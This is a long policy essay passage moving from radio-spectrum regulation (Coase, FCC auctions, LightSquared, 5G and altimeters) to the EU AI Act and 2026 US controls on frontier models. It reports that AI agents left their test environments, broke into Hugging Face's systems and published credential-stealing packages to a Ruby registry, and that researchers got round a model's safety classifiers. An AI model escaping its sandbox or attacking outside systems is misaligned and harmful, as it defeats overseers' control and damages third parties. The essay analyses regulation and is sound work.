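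Rosston's point about handsets is the strongest objection to Hausman's estimate. Even Hausman's lowest case implies about 12 million subscribers in 1983, whereas the real service took four years to reach one million. The loss was therefore probably well below $100 billion. Rosston still accepted that new services can bring consumers very large benefits and that regulators should not delay them needlessly.

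Nobody at the time knew how large the benefits would be. In 1980 AT&T, which had invented the technology, asked the consultancy McKinsey to forecast the market. McKinsey predicted 900,000 cellphones in 2000, but the actual number was more than 109 million. A company that guesses wrong, however, does not normally stop its competitors from trying.

### Coase's case for tradable rights

Ronald Coase's 1959 article attacked the assumption behind the FCC's procedures that only officials could keep spectrum users from interfering with each other. The Supreme Court had reasoned in 1943 that the limited number of frequencies made government control necessary. Coase replied that land, labour and capital are scarce too, and people buy them. The Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* quotes his comparison with a field on which one person plants a crop, another builds a house and a third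 knocks the house down to make a car park. The result would be chaos because nobody owned the field.

Coase also thought regulators were wrong to try to minimise interference. "The aim should be to maximize output," he wrote, and some interference is worth putting up with. Suppose a taxi company's transmitter spoils reception for some of a radio station's listeners, which costs the station $10,000 a year in advertising, and a filter costing $3,000 a year would fix it. The two would agree to install the filter whoever held the right. If the station had a right to clear reception, the taxi company would pay for the filter. Otherwise the station would pay, because $3,000 is less than $10,000. If the filter cost $20,000, the interference would continue, and the station would be compensated only if it held the right. An official would have to learn both figures to reach the same result.

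Coase accepted that bargaining takes time and money. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, stress that he weighed these costs against those of government allocation. He expected owners to do better than officials in most cases, because officials have no prices to guide them and cannot know what every business knows. The FCC decided together what a frequency was for and who got it, but Coase treated these as separate decisions. The government could auction licences while still fixing their use, as the law student Leo Herzel had suggested in 1951. Coase considered this a limited reform, because the buyer would have little left to decide.

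Hazlett and colleagues quote Dale Hatfield and Phil Weiser's objection that rights to spectrum are much harder to define than rights to land. Signal strength at a boundary varies with the height of the aerial, the time and the season, and it is unclear whether a court should rely on measurements or on statistical models. Hazlett and colleagues answer that regulators face the same physical problems, and that their usual solution, leaving wide gaps between stations, is very wasteful. About 83% of local television channels carried no station even after the switch to digital broadcasting.

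Negotiation is a good way to handle interference from a change of use where a few companies hold neighbouring licences. It works less well where the interference would affect the owners of millions of receivers, who have no licences to bargain with.

### Auctions and flexible-use licences

At a congressional hearing in 1958, a CBS executive called the sale of the airwaves "a new and novel concept". The FCC continued to choose between applicants at hearings until cellular licensing made this impractical. It received 194 applications for the 30 largest markets and 567 for the markets ranked 61 to 90. It then switched to lotteries and received more than 90,000 applications for the remaining markets. Davis notes that many of these applicants had no interest in running a telephone system and hoped to profit from winning a licence.

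Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the FCC held its first on 25 July 1994, selling ten paging licences for $617 million. In March 1995 it sold 99 licences for mobile telephone service for $7 billion. Because a network needs licences in many areas, the FCC offered them all at once, in repeated rounds, and let everyone see the bids. A company that was outbid in one city could change its plans for the cities nearby. By the end of 2008 the FCC had sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion.

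The new licences also gave holders more freedom. Under a flexible-use licence for mobile service, the FCC limits the transmitter's power, the signal strength at the edge of the licensed area, and the stray energy that reaches neighbouring frequencies. The holder can change the technology and the service, and can sell the licence with the FCC's consent. Phone companies later moved from voice calls to mobile internet on the same frequencies without first persuading the FCC that people would want the new service.

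Hazlett and colleagues estimate that auctions saved the American economy about $17 billion. This is roughly a third of the money the auctions raised, so it apparently reflects the harm of raising the same revenue through taxes. It is little help in judging the value of letting holders change the use, which was probably the more important reform.

Flexible licences also cover only part of the spectrum. Demand for mobile data soared after the iPhone appeared in 2007, but in most countries phone companies could not legally or practically buy frequencies from broadcasters or the public sector, so governments went back to reallocating bands themselves (Sims, *Spectrum policy*). Hazlett told Tews (2026), in *Does Our Spectrum System Need to Be Revamped?*, that the FCC still decides whether a new band will go to mobile phones, Wi-Fi or satellites, and that companies still lobby it for the use they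 prefer.

### LightSquared and GPS

LightSquared held licences for satellite telephone service on frequencies just below those of GPS. Since 2003 the FCC had let satellite companies add ground stations, originally to fill gaps in coverage. LightSquared planned about 40,000 of them, which would have formed a national 4G network. On 26 January 2011 the FCC waived a rule that every handset must also work by satellite, on condition that the company first resolve any interference with GPS.

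GPS satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so a ground station one kilometre from a receiver, sending the same power towards it, would deliver a signal 400 million times stronger. Tests in the first half of 2011 showed that LightSquared's channel closest in frequency to GPS disrupted many kinds of receiver, including some in aircraft. The company offered to start with a lower-frequency channel, further from the GPS band.

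Government engineers tested that plan in the autumn. Mobile phones generally kept working, but 69 of the 92 other receivers suffered harmful interference at a signal strength equivalent to that 100 metres from a station. Surveyors' and farmers' receivers were especially vulnerable because they took in a wide range of frequencies for greater accuracy.

LightSquared complained that the tests were rigged and objected to the threshold for harm. The engineers counted a receiver as affected if its signal-to-noise ratio fell by one decibel, equivalent to about 26% more noise. A driver might not notice that, but a pilot landing in bad weather needs a margin for other things that could go wrong.

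On 14 February 2012 the NTIA advised the FCC that there was no practical way to prevent the interference at that time. The FCC said it would withdraw the waiver, and LightSquared filed for bankruptcy in May. In 2020 the FCC approved a much lower-power network for the company, by then renamed Ligado, limiting its stations to about 10 watts. The Defense Department objected, and Ligado went bankrupt in January 2025 without having built a national network.

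Bazelon (2011), in *Cost of Regulatory Risk for Wireless Spectrum Values*, had made an economic case for LightSquared. He argued that a licence keeps its full value only if holders can transfer it easily and need not fear that a later policy change will impair it, so blocking the network to satisfy GPS companies would make every licence riskier. This is a fair point about licence holders' expectations, but GPS users had expectations too. Satellites with faint signals had long used the nearby frequencies, and a buyer of a tractor or a surveying set had no reason to check whether that might change.

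LightSquared and GPS users could not strike the kind of bargain Coase described because the licence did not state how strong a neighbouring signal GPS receivers had to tolerate, so neither side knew which rights it owned. Nobody could sell consent on behalf of millions of GPS users, either. LightSquared could have paid for better filters in new equipment, but replacing the receivers already inside aircraft and farm machinery would have been slow and costly.

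### 5G beside the runway

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground, which enables landings in poor visibility, as the FAA explains. Altimeters use frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz. In 2020 the FCC decided to move satellite companies out of the frequencies from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz, part of the C-band, and auction them for flexible use, leaving a gap of 220 megahertz below the altimeters' frequencies.

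That October RTCA, an aviation standards organisation, warned that strong 5G signals could disrupt altimeters across the gap. The FCC considered its limits sufficient and opened the auction in December. The FAA did not restrict flights until December 2021, a few weeks before the networks were due to start. It prohibited landings that depended on an altimeter at airports where 5G might interfere, unless it had cleared the aircraft type.

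AT&T and Verizon postponed their launch twice and switched on most of their transmitters on 19 January 2022, after agreeing to leave off those nearest certain runways. Several foreign airlines cancelled flights to the United States that day. The FAA examined altimeter models one by one and within weeks had cleared most of the American airline fleet for most airports. Airlines then fitted filters or new altimeters, and the FAA required airliners to have them by February 2024. The phone companies agreed to limit their signals near airports until 2028.

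The phone companies had bought their licences before the FAA told them of any restrictions, so they paid for rights they could not fully use at first. The airlines paid to alter equipment that the FAA had approved. Both could reasonably say that they had followed the rules.

### Why limits on transmitters were not enough

A receiver's filter weakens signals gradually beyond the edge of its band, so a very strong neighbouring signal can still get through and overload the circuits behind it. A tighter limit on stray emissions does not help, because the interfering energy is on frequencies that the transmitter is allowed to use. Lowering the transmitter's power does help, but it takes away what the licensee paid for. How far to lower it depends on the worst receiver in use, and the FCC set no standard for GPS receivers or altimeters.

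A regulator that protects every receiver rewards manufacturers who save money on filters, but one that protects none may endanger people who bought poor equipment in good faith. In 1982, Congress gave the FCC power to set interference standards for home electronics, in the same law that let it drop CB licences. The FCC mostly left the matter to manufacturers, and the power did not cover aircraft altimeters.

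In April 2023 the FCC adopted a policy statement on receivers. In it, the FCC told manufacturers and users to expect new services in neighbouring bands and to design receivers that can withstand signals from outside their own channel. The FCC also said it might set a signal level that receivers have to tolerate before their users can claim harmful interference, which LightSquared's licence had lacked. The statement did not set such a level for any band or require anyone to replace a receiver, so its main effect was to weaken future complaints from users of poor receivers.

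For the next C-band decision, regulators dealt with receivers in advance. In July 2025 Congress restored the FCC's power to hold auctions and ordered it to sell at least 100 megahertz between 3.98 and 4.2 gigahertz, right next to the band that altimeters use. In January 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a standard for all altimeters. According to the FAA's *Requirements for Interference Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), the standard matches the best interference rejection that current technology can achieve without making altimeters perform worse.

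The FCC adopted its own order on 22 July 2026, the same week the FAA issued the final altimeter rule. The FCC will auction 3,248 flexible-use licences covering 160 megahertz, from 3.98 to 4.14 gigahertz. This shrinks the gap below the altimeters from 220 megahertz to 60. The auction will start on 27 April 2027 (Telecompaper, *FCC confirms final timetable for Upper-C band spectrum auction*). Winners may start service in the 75 largest markets in December 2030 and elsewhere in July 2031 (Forrester 2026, *FCC*). The satellite companies that now use the band estimate that moving will cost $4.33 billion (Neenan 2026, *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*).

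This time the phone companies will also help pay for the altimeters. *FCC Proposes Rebates for Radio Altimeter Upgrades* (Ryan 2026) describes fixed payments that depend on the category of aircraft, the number of altimeters and the difficulty of the work. Coase might have approved of making the newcomer pay, though he would have preferred the parties to agree the price. The FCC chose fixed sums to avoid arguments over individual bills, which is sensible given the cost of bargaining with thousands of aircraft owners. Britain had similarly made the winners of its 4G licences pay for television filters.

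Airliners must have the new altimeters by 30 December 2030, about when service starts, but other aircraft with altimeters, including many private ones, have until 31 October 2034. Some of these could therefore fly near the new transmitters with old altimeters for almost four years.

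## The EU AI Act's separate rules for uses and models

When the FCC first auctioned the C-band, it limited the transmitters and paid little attention to receivers, so regulators had to write the altimeter rules afterwards. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had a similar gap. It covered uses of AI but included almost nothing on the models behind them. Legislators noticed before the law passed and added a second set of rules for models.

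### Four levels of risk

The Commission sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It proposed to ban a few practices, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, would be subject to strict requirements. Providers of limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, would have to ensure people were told they were dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, would be subject to no new requirements.

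A system counts as high-risk if the Act lists its use, as it does for hiring, credit scoring and assessing students. It also counts if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that EU law already requires an independent body to check. Both tests depend on the purpose assigned by the provider, which is the company that puts the system on the market. American radio law also relied on a stated purpose in 1912, when it required each licence to say what the station was for.

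A general-purpose model has no single purpose to state. In essays on legal definitions of AI for Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues give the example of a teacher who uses a language model to evaluate students. Under the final Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider. It is unclear whether this makes the teacher or the school responsible for the risk management and documentation that the Act expects of a software company. Making the model's developer responsible instead would also be a problem, because the developer cannot predict every risky use. If it had to train a separate version for each one it did predict, the model would no longer be general-purpose.

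### How the model rules got in

*ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) disputes the common criticism that ChatGPT took the negotiators by surprise. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, and he helped shape the model rules. His institute and others pointed out the gap in a public consultation in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of member governments, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France, the next chair, proposed separate rules. By late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties.

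After ChatGPT made regulating general-purpose models urgent, the EU's institutions disagreed about how to do it. According to Lenhart and colleagues, the European Parliament wanted public disclosures about every large model, and the Commission wanted heavier duties for the most capable ones. The Council preferred a voluntary code because it feared that regulation would hold back young European companies. Accounts differ on who proposed what, as Uuk credits Parliament with a tiered scheme. The December 2023 deal combined all three ideas, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

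Uuk is right that people identified the problem early. But the negotiators added the model rules to a law designed for products with a purpose, and some of its older definitions did not suit those rules.

### What a model's developer must do

The Act treats a model as a component and a system as a product built with it. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission gave a rule of thumb that a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with about a billion parameters typically takes that many operations. The rule has exceptions both ways. For example, a model that only transcribes speech does not qualify, however many operations its training took.

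Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains this exemption by the control a developer gives up when it publishes the weights. The Act does not apply that reasoning to the most capable models, for which open and closed developers have the same duties.

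Those models fall into a higher tier, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

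Developers in the higher tier must notify the Commission and evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Like SB 1047, the Act mostly regulates the developer's conduct and has no list of prohibited model abilities. But the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market, which could work as a capability-level control.

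A single product can fall under both sets of rules. Suppose a software firm builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model. OpenAI has to document the model, the firm has to manage the hiring tool's risks, and an employer who uses it has to provide human oversight and keep the tool's logs for at least six months. So far only OpenAI's duties apply, because the EU has postponed the others.

### The dispute over 10^25

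In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche think the threshold may soon be a poor guide to risk. They wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, with support or input from Amazon, Microsoft and others. They repeat the familiar point about small models and add distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. They also object that the threshold favours some technical designs over others, whereas the use rules apply to a hiring tool however it works. Lenhart and colleagues add that models of every size can produce false information or biased answers.

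The argument from bias is weaker than the others. Bias does the most damage when an employer or a bank relies on a model's answer, and the high-risk rules are supposed to deal with that.

Defenders of the threshold reply that it is only a starting point. Recital 111 of the Act describes an "initial threshold" that officials should adjust over time and supplement with capability tests. The Commission can change the number without new legislation from Parliament and the Council.

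The Commission's power to update the training-compute threshold is a good answer to the complaint that the number will go out of date, provided the Commission uses it. The threshold in the official text was still 10^25 at the end of July 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. The FCC took 28 years to drop one outdated condition on radio amplifiers. The answer is less convincing for capable models that needed little training compute, like o1-mini. The Act covers such a model if its capabilities are high enough, but either the developer has to recognise this or the Commission has to find out.

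### The use rules slip

The EU postponed the high-risk duties with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those duties were due to start. The main dates are now these:

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
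| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the Act's list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

According to the regulation, standards setting out how companies could comply were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. Legislators therefore concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs too much. Meyers and colleagues add that the Act had become a focus of the political argument over Europe's weak economic competitiveness.

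The delay will last longer for some products. If a company has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling the same type without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without meeting them. The FCC similarly let shops keep selling approved models when it barred new foreign routers.

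Zvi Mowshowitz argues that officials who regulate use have to check on everyone, which partly explains why the model rules kept to their timetable. The duties for high-risk uses need standards for hospitals, banks and schools, and authorities in 27 countries, while the model rules need one office in Brussels and cover far fewer companies. The model rules also demanded less at first, because nobody could enforce them for a year and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

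The limited-risk rules mostly started on time, on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines unless this is obvious, and generated images, sound and text must carry a marking that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that AI can persuade people even when they know they are talking to a chatbot, so a label removes only part of the risk (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

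### A ban that covers makers and users

After "nudification" apps spread, the Omnibus also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban was not in the 2021 proposal. Legislators had to amend the Act within two years, which supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection that legislators cannot list the uses of a new technology in advance.

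The ban applies different tests to professional users and providers. A professional user breaks it only by using an AI system for the purpose of producing such material. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for this, or by failing to take reasonable precautions when selling an ordinary image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material. Precautions could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse.

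The provider's duty therefore does not depend on what a customer intends, although the regulation lets companies keep developing the underlying ability to generate images. This approach avoids the problem Canada had with car-theft devices, where a ban on the ability would have caught garage-door openers, but it requires a judgement about which precautions are adequate. That judgement will be hardest for open-weight models, because users can remove many of the precautions. The regulation says only that corrective measures should take account of how the provider released the system.

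### The code and the first enforcement case

The Act leaves the details of the model duties to a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Nearly a thousand participants helped draft the code, which appeared on 10 July 2025. More than twenty companies have signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Under the Omnibus, signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, but the Commission has to consider a company's commitments when it sets a fine.

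Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

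Soares reported that the office had 145 staff in July, 38 of them working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI urged the office to concentrate on the few developers of the most capable models. That seems feasible, whereas the FCC's four mobile teams had to police more than a million CB licensees.

By mid-October the EU AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the questions covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported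 that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The companies may have a defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already disputing the Act's reach in October.

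The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* argues for a wider reading of the Act. OpenAI never meant to release the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released that model on 9 July, before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The institute argues that Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, and that a useful report then had to include the internal model too. The Act also requires adversarial testing, so it would be odd if an accident during such a test did not count. Some scholars go further and think a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although the Commission can enforce this only after launch.

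The institute's main argument works in OpenAI's case because a released model was involved. It would not help against a company whose unreleased model did the same thing alone. Deleting the exemption would also remove protection from university researchers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that researchers already risk falling under the Act, even outside Europe. A trigger based on research spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, could cover a large company's unreleased models without covering universities.

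Reporting duties are also uncertain, because the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems. The definition covers death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. "Property" apparently means physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission's guidelines and the code both add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither is binding law. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but not an earlier one, in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials.

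### Pressure from outside Europe

After the EU fined Google €890 million under a law other than the AI Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The policy analyst Anton Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and thinks governments outside the United States and China should concentrate on how people deploy AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) compared twenty jurisdictions outside those two countries and found that most already do. Of the twenty, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions on what people do with a system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do.

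The EU's rules could still influence models elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that the rules would change little abroad, because companies can easily write fuller documents for Europe and sell the same model everywhere. They also cite an opposing argument that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second argument is more persuasive for measures built in during training than for output filters, which a company can switch on in one country and off in another.

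## United States controls on AI developers and models

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that resembled the EU's rules for high-risk uses, and like the EU, it backed away before the rules took effect. From 30 June 2026, the law would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care and assess the impact of their systems every year. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

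Colorado's new law covers software that companies use to "materially influence" decisions such as those about jobs, health care and housing. An employer must tell people that it uses such a tool and, if the decision goes against them, describe the tool's part in it within 30 days, as CFO Dive reported. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* notes that legislators kept duties on disclosure and record-keeping but dropped the duty of care and the yearly assessments. Companies therefore don't have to check each year whether their software treats applicants fairly. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

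Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both Colorado laws, called the 2024 law "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). The new law's phrase "materially influence" is about as open as "substantial factor" in Texas's failed HB 1709, so judges may still have to decide what it covers. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. The US Justice Department has intervened in that suit, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

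### Three state laws on large developers

California, New York and Illinois have chosen to regulate the companies that build the largest models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the figure also used in the vetoed SB 1047. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

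New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

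These laws come close to the entity-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, but they use revenue instead of research spending. Revenue is easier to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities, but it is a worse guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet could train a very capable model and escape the main duties. California's law has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, so a company can comply by describing its risks honestly and then accepting them.

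The developers disagree about whether state AI laws should stay in force. Chris Lehane of OpenAI wants states to pass near-identical laws that Congress can then adopt nationally, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic opposes any federal law that would override state laws unless it is at least as strong. President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, and in June 2026 members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft bill that would temporarily suspend some of them. The bill had not become law by the end of September.

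### Claude Mythos and the order of 2 June

The federal government had no statute of this kind when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not yet release the model to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared such a model could make large-scale cyberattacks more likely that year. Without a government order, the company limited access to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find the weaknesses in their own software before attackers had similar tools. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

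President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to strengthen government networks and to set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies can coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These instructions rely on existing government powers and do not restrict any model.

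The order set up a voluntary review of AI models. Agencies would design a classified test of a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, would then decide whether a model scored high enough to be a "covered frontier model". Its developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could help officials choose those partners. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), while some industry officials had wanted 14.

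The trigger is a model's abilities, not its training compute. How to measure those abilities is disputed, and the order lets the NSA director settle the question in secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the measure is sound.

Trump also declared that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This declaration applies only to that section, and another clause preserves whatever powers departments hold under other laws. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) wondered whether officials would use the review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions.

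### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Only a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic had worked with the government beforehand to look for weaknesses in the safeguards, and officials raised no objection to the launch, according to The Decoder.

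Three days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case written code to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic (2026) later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government published neither its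 letter nor any contrary evidence.

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for exports that would otherwise not need one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. This letter covered every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it, a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

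Both grounds required Commerce to go beyond its earlier practice. It had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to give the department that power, which suggests they thought it did not already have it. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter.

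On 26 June, Commerce let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings about ways round its safeguards, staff and computing power for joint research, and help writing a common industry standard.

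### OpenAI's preview and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned a public launch for its GPT-5.6 models, but on 26 June it released them only to about 20 companies. Two White House offices had asked for the delay, according to Quartz (2026), and Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. Tom's Hardware reported, citing sources, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default, arguing that it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend networks. The general release followed on 9 July.

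The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was complete but would not disclose its contents. The next day officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) describes the main terms, based on accounts from people familiar with the meeting. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. The government will keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it, and the developer's employees may have limited access during that time.

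The framework apparently excludes open-weight models. These include the Chinese releases that most worry US officials, though their developers would be unlikely to volunteer anyway. They also include models from American developers, some of whom fear that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. The exclusion is odd from a safety point of view, because review before release matters most for models that nobody can switch off afterwards.

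Reviewing products only when they are nearly finished leaves another gap. The government had already reviewed GPT-5.6 when its most powerful version, Sol, took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The internal model that did most of the damage had no launch date, so such a review would never have covered it.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes industry concerns that firms that had not attended the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for the framework to be published (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what the public did not know, including which models the framework covers.

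At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment after a meeting with Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities, give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, accept independent audits, and have a board committee review progress. Trump called the pact "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. The Illinois law will require audits of the large developers it covers from 2028.

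### The dispute over de facto licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, set out the fullest criticism in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government's steps together created a licensing regime, though no single step did. After Commerce had forced Anthropic's models off the market, OpenAI could hardly treat a request from the same government as optional. Congress had passed no law giving the president control over the release of AI models. Because the rules were secret, companies, courts and voters could not tell whether officials were applying them evenly.

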